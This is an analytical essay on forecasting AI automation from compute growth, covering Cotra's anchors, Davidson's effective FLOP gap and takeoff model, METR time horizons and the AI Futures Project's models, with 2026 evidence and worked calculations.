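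GPT-6 Astra is an early test of the trend of 15-fold growth a year. If OpenAI trained it on $10^{27}$ FLOP and methods kept improving threefold a year, its effective compute in September 2026 was about $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. The trend would have reached $3 \times 10^{30}$ by then, so Astra was about five months behind. If methods have instead improved tenfold a year since mid-2025, Astra was slightly ahead.

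Using the wrong base year can easily shift the projected date by more than a year. Barnett's later median of $10^{32}$ is in 2023 terms. If methods improve threefold a year, it equals nearly $3 \times 10^{33}$ in 2020 terms, which moves the date in the 15-fold case from the start of 2028 to early 2029.

### Which estimates fit the evidence of 2026

In 2026, AI models solved famous open problems in mathematics with little physical compute by the standards of earlier forecasts. Most of Anthropic's models that year used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. However, AI models still couldn't do all cognitive work. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*, 2026).

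This makes the lowest estimates less likely. Astra used about 1,000 times as many operations as Cotra's figure for a brain growing up. If methods improve threefold a year, its effective compute is about 90 times the median of her lifetime anchor. But Cotra expected better methods to halve this anchor only every three and a half years, because it already assumes fairly efficient learning. At that rate, Astra's effective compute is only a third of the anchor's median, so the evidence isn't quite conclusive. It also counts against the low requirements in the direct approach's distribution, such as the $10^{25}$ that follows from a paper-length text and a slowdown of 290.

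The highest estimates have also lost support, because models can do long tasks without being trained on feedback that takes equally long to arrive. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. Most of such a model's training is next-token prediction, which gives immediate feedback.

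The Astral Codex Ten retrospective instead takes METR's results to rule out the seconds-long horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative. But this confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before it gets useful feedback in training. If models trained mostly on immediate feedback can do a day's work, that supports the short-horizon anchor. That anchor's median of $10^{32}$ is also about 100 times Astra's effective compute, so nobody has tested it yet.

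Cotra has since given another reason to doubt the longest horizons, arguing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that very few tasks are inherently a year long. A team can divide a large software project into pieces that take a few weeks, whereas nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and divide the work while others did it, and together they might complete projects of any size. She doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

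In that essay, from early 2026, Cotra also revised a forecast she had made in January. She had expected the best time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but after Opus 4.6 she guessed more than 100 hours. She also returned to her January estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which other forecasters had called rather high.

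Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about other cognitive work. A model can check a proof step by step, so a short horizon should be enough for mathematics. Managing an organisation or choosing a research programme gives slower, less clear feedback, so the long-horizon anchor could still be right for such work. Davidson's effective FLOP gap, between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all, is an attempt to estimate how much more compute the hardest work requires.

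The middle of Cotra's distribution therefore remains plausible, but with more weight on its lower half. Removing only the lifetime and evolution anchors hardly changes the midpoint, because the first lowers it and the second raises it. If one also doubles the weight of the short-horizon anchor and halves the weights of the long-horizon anchor, the genome anchor and the possibility that all the anchors are too low, the midpoint falls from about $10^{35}$ to between $10^{33}$ and $10^{34}$ FLOP. The new weights are a judgement, and the resulting midpoint could easily be wrong by two or three orders of magnitude in either direction. Astra's effective compute was about $10^{30}$ FLOP by the same measure, which would leave a gap of three to four orders of magnitude.

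Some forecasters now estimate the requirement from what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), estimates how much effective compute a fully automated programmer would need by extrapolating from one of three measures: how much AI speeds up coding, its time horizon, or AI companies' revenue. It gives the most weight to the speed-up in coding. This approach avoids comparison with the brain, and forecasters can correct the estimate every few months using new data.

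## Davidson's estimate of the gap between partial and full automation

AI could do a large share of cognitive work well before it can do all of it. The length of that interval depends partly on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured this difference in compute. His effective FLOP gap is the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks divided by the compute needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of them, both stated in terms of 2020 methods. His best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considered one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

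Unlike the effective FLOP gap, the remaining gap is measured from the largest training run to date, so it shrinks as runs grow and methods improve. Under Davidson's median requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP for full automation, it was about 11.5 orders of magnitude in 2022, when the largest known run had used $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It is about six orders of magnitude for GPT-6 Astra, which has an effective compute of roughly $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. The effective FLOP gap stays at four orders of magnitude because it compares two fixed requirements, $10^{32}$ FLOP for partial automation and $10^{36}$ for full.

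### How Davidson measures 20 percent

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does. By this definition, a plumber is doing a cognitive task when finding out why a pipe leaks, but not when turning the wrench.

Each task is weighted by how much people earned doing it in 2020. If an engineer earned $50 an hour and spent 400 hours that year writing reports, that would add $20,000 to the weight of report writing. The weights stay at their 2020 values because automation usually makes a task a smaller part of the economy, as happened with growing food. If the weights changed over time, AI could automate more and more work while the measured share of automated tasks hardly rose.

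AI can "readily" perform a task if companies would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. For example, an AI can't readily write good presentations if it needs a plan in a special format that takes hours to prepare. AI can readily *automate* a task if there is also enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who does the task. Neither definition requires companies to have made the changes.

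Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single application such as driving might account for most of the total, and at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that could do 20 percent of that labour would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

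Nobody can measure the gap directly, so Davidson combined eight lines of indirect evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Suggested gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | At most 12 | 5 |
| Limits of the AI systems of 2022 | At most about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between tasks | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one field | About 5 | 3 |
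| Time until useful feedback | More than 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The first two lines only set upper limits on the gap. The AI of 2022 clearly couldn't do 20 percent of cognitive work, so the gap had to be smaller than the distance from its training compute ($3 \times 10^{24}$) to the full requirement ($10^{36}$), which is about 11.5 orders of magnitude. (The shorter summary gives this limit as 7.5, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Davidson also thought a run 300 times larger would still fall short of 20 percent, which lowers the limit to about nine orders of magnitude.

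**Differences between tasks.** Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on language benchmarks. He projected that the models would need four to five orders of magnitude more compute to score 90 percent on the hardest benchmark than on the easiest. The *Takeoff speeds report* reduces this to three orders of magnitude, because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training task and because newer scaling laws predict larger gains from each increase in compute. It then adds two orders of magnitude, because researchers pick benchmarks of suitable difficulty for current models, while the difficulty of paid work varies much more.

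The gap also depends on the type of training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, the gap could be as large as eight orders of magnitude.

**Progress within one field.** GPT-3 had about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. After using both, Davidson roughly estimated that two more steps of this size would take AI from 20 percent of language tasks to all of them, a gap of five orders of magnitude, or four with better scaling laws. In the board game Go, about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points, so covering that range took four to nine doublings (one to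 three orders of magnitude). Davidson gave the Go result more weight than the GPT comparison because it measures AI directly against people. But he thought both results underestimate the gap, since covering the human range in one field is easier than covering it across all paid work, and he settled on about five orders of magnitude.

One line of evidence uses Cotra's effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a model helped. If the first 20 percent of tasks need a horizon of ten seconds and the hardest need a month, the horizons differ by about five orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this evidence little weight because he wasn't sure the concept was useful.

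**Animal brains.** A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better organisation. Together these make the step from chimpanzee to human roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in model size, which takes 100 times the training compute if data grow with model size. If that step is enough to cross the gap, the gap is one to two orders of magnitude. A rat's brain is about 100 times smaller than a human's. Davidson thought it "not crazy" that rats could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would make the gap four to six orders of magnitude.

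Davidson estimated from several studies of brain scans and test scores that a brain 10 percent larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times larger and add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He guessed that this range would span the gap between partial and full automation. A model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude, or one if he counted only the compute used in a lifetime of learning.

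This last estimate is very weak. The studies compare people whose brains mostly differ in volume by 10 or 20 percent, and the calculation extends the result to a tenfold difference. It also assumes that the whole correlation is causal. More basically, brains of different sizes have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses, while AI has different ones. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. Davidson recognised that this makes both brain comparisons underestimate the gap, and adjusted them upwards.

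The difficulty of automating only part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap, though it doesn't imply a particular number. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and a company can't usefully bring in AI until the AI can do 80 of those 90. AI could then improve for years with little effect on any job, and soon afterwards take over nearly all jobs.

If the feedback line is counted as 5 and human brains as 2.5, the weighted average of the five numerical guesses is 4.2. The job argument lowers this slightly, to Davidson's estimate of four. The machine-learning evidence points to five, and the biological evidence to two or three. The machine-learning evidence seems more relevant because it reflects how unevenly AI learns different tasks. In 2026, AI proved famous conjectures while the best models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, which also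 suggests large differences between tasks.

Davidson's guess also depends on how much compute full automation requires. He would guess a gap of two to three orders of magnitude if it required only $10^{30}$ FLOP, and five to six orders of magnitude if it required $10^{38}$ or more.

### The model as a loop

Davidson built an economic simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate how long AI would take to cross the gap. He uses "takeoff" to mean the period from 20 percent to full automation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone run the model with their own assumptions. In the model's feedback loop, a larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks. That AI then does part of the research on chips and algorithms, and part of the work in the wider economy. Chips and algorithms improve faster, and there is more money to spend on chips, so the next training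 run has more effective compute.

The first equation breaks effective compute into its sources:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = S \times H \times M$$

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and M is the dollars spent on the largest run. Because the three are multiplied together, their continuous growth rates add.

The second equation relates research to results:

$$g_S = r \times g_R$$

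Here $g_R$ is the growth rate of cumulative research on algorithms, and $g_S$ is the resulting growth rate of their efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency r times. Davidson's central estimate of r is 1.25 for algorithms, and a matching equation for chips uses 5.2. The chip figure is based on the period from 2006 to 2022, when the FLOP per dollar of graphics chips grew 28 percent a year and cumulative research grew 5.4 percent a year. The algorithm figure is less certain. Data on image recognition suggested 2.5, and Davidson halved it because he expected slower progress towards something nobody had done before.

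The third equation adds AI workers. In its simplest form, if AI does a fraction f of research tasks, the amount of research done each year is

$$R = L^{1-f} A^{f}$$

where L is human labour and A is AI labour, measured in the same units. With no automation only people count, and with full automation only AI does. If AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people and does half the tasks, research runs at ten times the human rate.

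That version is too generous, because it lets unlimited AI labour on some tasks make up for scarce human labour on others. The full model limits this substitution. When AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least $1/(1-x)$. Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks that only people can do keep the factor below about $1/(1-x)^3$. Automating 20 percent of research therefore speeds it up by 1.25 to 2 times, automating half by 2 to 8 times, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64 times. The model also reserves some tasks for equipment, or for computing experiments in the case of algorithms, so unlimited AI labour can't speed up research indefinitely.

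Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value when it can readily automate 6 percent of tasks. Spending then grows 17 percent a year on chip research and 25 percent a year on algorithm research, and the largest training run's share of the world's chips grows by up to a factor of three each year until it reaches a cap. He estimates that this extra investment contributes more to research growth than AI labour does until AI has automated about a quarter of tasks, or somewhat more after allowing for bottlenecks.

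The model represents chip factory construction more crudely. In it, chip spending rises with the whole economy, although companies would probably direct much of the gain from automation into making more chips. Greenblatt, who reviewed Epoch AI's later model GATE, thinks it handles this better.

### How long the crossing takes

If effective compute keeps growing at a constant rate, the time to cross the gap is its size in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. The standard growth rate of 15 times a year adds 1.18 orders of magnitude annually, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes $4/1.18 = 3.4$ years to cross. If physical compute grows only 2.5 times a year, in line with recent chip sales, and methods still improve threefold each year, effective compute grows 7.5 times a year and crossing the gap takes 4.6 years.

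| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 7.5 times a year | Years at 15 times a year | Years at 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (1 order of magnitude) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 times (2) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 times (4) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 million times (8) | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

Davidson's median is also about three years, but he used a different method. In his simple calculation without AI labour, effective compute grows fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold later, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. His fuller model, which includes delays such as the slow build-up of research, gives 12 to 14 years without AI labour and five with it. He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with random inputs and discarded combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy. This reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of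 magnitude. Some runs also made research easier to automate than other work, and the median time to cross the gap fell to 2.9 years.

| Estimate of the crossing time in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a median requirement of about $10^{36}$ FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations with a median requirement of about $10^{31}$ FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
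| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

Davidson's own range is wider than the model's because he gave some weight to a sudden jump in ability that the model can't produce, and because he expected delays in deploying AI, collecting data and moving people to new work.

The 3.4-year and 2.9-year figures agree mostly by coincidence, because the first assumes fast growth and no extra help from AI, while the second assumes slow growth and a lot of help. Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, but most later estimates are between 2 and 10. If effective compute really grows 15-fold a year and AI labour also shortens the crossing by a factor of 2.5, the average in his simulations, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes only 1.4 years to cross. That is probably too short, because chip supply limits how long such growth can last and recent growth may already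 include some help from AI. Two to five years is a more reasonable range.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's draft, calls the gap the model's most important parameter. In Davidson's own tests, the gap ranked second to the requirement for full automation. A lower requirement would shorten the crossing time, partly because it leaves less room for a large gap. Developers would also reach the 20 percent mark sooner, while their largest runs still used a small share of the world's chips, and could then cross much of the gap just by using more chips.

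A sudden jump in training compute could still happen. A 100-day run on all the chips that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would use about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, at least 1.5 orders of magnitude more than most of its 2026 models used. Davidson noted the odd implication that larger training runs today make a sudden jump later less likely, although they might also bring advanced AI closer.

Progress can be fast without a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is still too steep to ski down. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted a slower course, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the probability of this slower course at 74 percent with a median requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP and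 49 percent with $10^{31}$. These economic results deserve less trust than those about AI's abilities, because the model assumes that companies deploy AI without delay.

### What a wider gap does to the dates

Davidson drew the counterintuitive conclusion that a slower takeoff means full automation arrives sooner. This follows if the compute required for full automation stays fixed. Suppose the requirement is $10^{36}$ FLOP and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The 20 percent mark then falls from $10^{32}$ to $10^{29}$ FLOP, which effective compute growing 15 times a year would reach about 2.6 years earlier. Partial automation would start sooner, and AI would speed up research during the extra years, bringing full automation forward. Without this feedback, the period of partial automation would be longer but the date of full automation wouldn't change.

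The gap can also widen because full automation requires more compute. If the 20 percent mark stays at $10^{32}$ and full automation needs $10^{39}$, the gap is again seven orders of magnitude, but full automation comes later. A forecaster who learns only that the gap is wider therefore can't tell whether to expect full automation sooner or later.

The second case also exposes a flaw in how the model fills in the rest of the curve. Davidson specifies two points, and the program calculates the others from them. It divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, puts 50 percent of tasks four steps below full automation, and continues the same spacing below 20 percent:

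| Share of tasks AI can do | Requirement with a gap of 4 (FLOP) | Requirement with a gap of 7 and the 20% mark fixed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 \times 10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 10% | $1.4 \times 10^{31}$ | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 20% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 50% | $5 \times 10^{33}$ | $10^{35}$ |
| 100% | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ |

Making the hardest tasks 1,000 times harder in the model also makes the easiest ones about 12 times easier, only because of the formula it uses. Investors in the model then recognize AI's potential about 2.4 years earlier. A critic rewrote the code so that the lower points depended only on the 20 percent mark. Crossing a gap of seven orders of magnitude then took 11 years instead of 8.6.

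A very small gap causes the reverse problem. Suppose AI that can do 20 percent of tasks needs just one addition to do them all. The formula then gives every task nearly the same compute requirement, so AI can't do even 5 percent of tasks until it can do almost all of them, and investors react three years later than in Davidson's best guess. But an addition that helps with the hardest tasks wouldn't make the easy ones harder.

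Davidson replied that if tasks above 20 percent lie close together in compute requirements, those below it probably do too. That is a fair default, but it shouldn't override evidence about the easy tasks. He had also admitted that the lower part of the curve was a compromise: he thought the distance from 1 to 20 percent was probably at least as large as the distance from 20 to 100, but the model makes it half as large. With equal distances, a requirement of $10^{30}$ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude would have meant that AI trained on $10^{22}$ FLOP could do 1 percent of cognitive work. That work would be worth $500 billion a year, and models trained on much more compute had brought in far less.

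The critic also objects that evidence for a wide gap is often evidence about other inputs, which is harder to fix by editing the program. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the tasks left to people probably also hold research back more than Davidson assumed. In one such case, the maximum speedup from automating half of research falls from 8 times to 3.5 times. If the gap is also seven and longer thinking can't substitute for training, full automation comes later in the model, even though its requirement is the same. The claim "slower takeoff, earlier full automation" is therefore true when only the gap changes, which may seldom happen in practice.

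Davidson also concluded that crossing the gap would take more than ten years only if full automation were very hard. This depends on investment holding up. Investors could lose patience if AI automated the easy tasks quickly and then ran short of good data for the rest. The arithmetic gives his conclusion some support, though. With flat spending, physical compute would grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year. If methods improved threefold a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would still take just 6.1 years. It would take more than ten years only if progress in methods also slowed sharply, for example to a factor of 1.5 a year, in which case it would take 11.4 years.

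### Whether one scale can hold all tasks

The model ranks tasks by how much effective compute AI needs to do them, and this order can differ from how hard people find them. It can therefore represent an AI that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at running an office, by placing mathematics low on the scale and office management high. Davidson found it more natural to imagine full automation as many specialised systems than as one general one. Such unevenness in AI's abilities is his main reason for thinking the gap is wide.

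The scale fails when a task's place on it depends on something other than effective compute, such as training data. A developer that builds thousands of practice problems in accounting may automate much of accounting without a larger pretraining run, while another with the same compute may automate programming instead. Developers therefore partly choose the order in which AI automates tasks, and they tend to favor tasks that are valuable and easy to check.

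Davidson listed the model's omission of data and training environments as one of its limitations, and suggested in the full report that a better version might measure a combined gap in compute and data. Crossing that gap would take longer if good data for the hardest tasks were slow to produce, and less time if AI could produce it. The model does account for running AI for longer on each task, which he estimated could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, compared with a gap of four.

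A task's place on the scale can also change as the economy does. Once a company has automated the steps before and after a task, the task often becomes more standardised and easier to automate. Davidson accepted this and thought it made both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A sudden move to full automation would need more capable AI because the surrounding tasks would not already be automated, while a slow transition would become easier as it went on.

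AI that can do every cognitive task of 2020 might not be able to do the jobs that people invent in response to it. Davidson treats a new job as a new use for tasks that AI can't yet do, and assumes that these tasks then hold the economy back more. But this makes the requirement for full automation depend on which jobs exist when AI reaches it, so a forecaster needs a view of how the transition will go before using the model to predict it. This matters little if the transition from partial to full automation takes three years, but it could matter a great deal if it takes 20.

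Some people object that machines have already automated more than 70 percent of the work of earlier centuries without causing explosive growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* replies that the growth rate depends on how quickly automation happens. Automating 90 percent of tasks can raise output per person tenfold, which means annual growth of less than 1 percent if it takes 300 years but more than 20 percent if it takes ten. Earlier automation also always left some work that only people could do.

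Davidson suggests that readers who doubt the share of tasks can be measured treat it as an arbitrary scale from the AI of 2023 to AI that can do everything. That is reasonable for the simulation, but it means no one can check the 20 percent mark, which is the mark's most useful feature. When he compared dates, Davidson paired a requirement of $10^{33}$ FLOP, close to the midpoint suggested by the evidence of 2026, with a gap of three orders of magnitude. This puts the 20 percent mark at $10^{30}$ FLOP, almost exactly where GPT-6 Astra is if methods have improved threefold a year. If those numbers are right, the best AI of late 2026 should be able to take on work worth about $10 trillion a year, given a year for companies to adapt. If it falls well short, either the requirement is higher or the gap is smaller.

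## Models that turn compute growth into dates

Davidson had to guess both of his thresholds, because no AI in 2023 was close to either. More recently, forecasters have started from an ability that researchers can measure in current models, then estimated how much it must improve and how quickly more compute and better methods will improve it. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

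### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. For most of them, METR paid professionals with about five years of experience to finish as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises:

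$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50 percent. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. If k is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would often be faster.

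In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the steps: two seconds for GPT-2, 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and about three hours for GPT-5. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The long-run rate stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster:

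| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Some of the difference between results on the two sets of tasks comes from their different scales. Costa compared seven models measured on both sets and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. But the trend since 2024 is much faster than the long-run trend on either set, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration.

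The measure became less reliable just as the forecasts began to depend on it. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but its hardest tasks take people only about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others.

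Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As of August, it had added no newer models, so forecasters have had no trustworthy time horizons for the best models since May.

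### Horizon growth as a function of compute growth

If compute has driven the growth in time horizons, a slowdown in compute should slow them as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much. They begin with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the gain from better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. The second equation comes from the economics of research. In it, more experiments bring faster progress, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

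The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by an elasticity, γ, which is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Writing g for a continuous growth rate,

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant. $A^{\beta}$ then grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that the ratio takes only months to settle when compute grows as fast as it does now.

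They then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's total research and development compute. Both grow at the same rate as the total, and the result is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{R\&D}$$

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. This requires γ to have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

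The historical ratio between growth in compute and growth in models' time horizons comes from OpenAI, the company with the most data available. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending on research compute from its tax filings and from Epoch AI, then converted dollars into operations by guessing which chips it used, at what price and how efficiently. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons rose along nearly parallel lines between 2018 and 2025, so the ratio is close to one.

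To check the power law, the researchers looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same methods. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91 percent of the variation within each group, or 95 percent after a correction for models trained on more or less text than is ideal. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. If effective compute grows at the standard rate of 15 times a year, the horizon would double every 6.8 months, very close to the doubling time METR measured over the same years. However, two families are not much evidence, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

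### What a slowdown would cost

For future compute, the study used OpenAI's projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In those projections, the company's compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, a model that succeeds at one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

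The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them would come after it starts. If growth halves on a certain date, a milestone that was two years away becomes four years away, and one that was five years away becomes ten. The flattening among the largest models would lengthen these delays. When the researchers let γ decline as the Llama and Qwen data suggest, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

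The same rule can turn the compute growth rates discussed earlier into dates. This table starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and takes a month of work as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away:

| Growth in a company's R&D compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times, about the historical rate | 7 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2.5 times, the recent growth in chip sales | 9 months | End of 2028 |
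| 1.5 times, with flat spending | 20 months | Summer 2032 |

In this model, a moderate slowdown in compute growth delays the predicted date by less than a year, partly because Opus 4.6 was already well ahead of the long-run trend. Flat spending delays it by four years.

The derivation's second equation treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make no difference. The study acknowledges that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up AI research without more chips, and that the forecasts hold only until such a process begins. An appendix adds human staff, whose number has grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, and finds that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. This correction is small, but it covers only human labour and not the case that matters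 most, in which AI suddenly multiplies the labour supply.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes that feedback. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then research during 2027. Its model defines three main milestones:

- With an Automated Coder, a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
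- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, which the group calls research taste. It makes human AI researchers obsolete.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The December 2025 version uses METR's data to estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute. The forecaster chooses the horizon at which coding would be fully automated, and the fitted curve gives the effective compute needed to reach it. The program then simulates the growth of effective compute, which depends on training compute, staff, experimental compute and the coding that AI already does. Once coding is fully automated (the "Automated Coder" milestone), further gains come mainly from better research taste, because the supply of experimental compute limits what faster coding can add. In most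 simulations, software contributes more to progress than chips do.

The hardest parameter to set describes whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Lifland and his colleagues expect that it does, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 30 months at a constant pace. The same growth takes 22 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 41 months if each takes 10 percent more. The effect grows with the number of doublings, and the model covers many. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from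 2028 to 2049.

The argument for accelerating doublings also has a weakness, because it is partly about how time horizons are measured. A model that can do a month-long task may need few new skills to do a two-month one. If so, its measured horizon would rise quickly without necessarily making a company better able to manage without programmers, and the horizon that corresponds to full automation might have to be set higher.

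A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. A model could have a horizon of years on such work and still be unable to replace a team whose work is harder to check.

### From time horizons to coding speed

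By August 2026 the group had lost confidence in time horizons and gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, from the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate, so the months remaining are

$$T = d \times \log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

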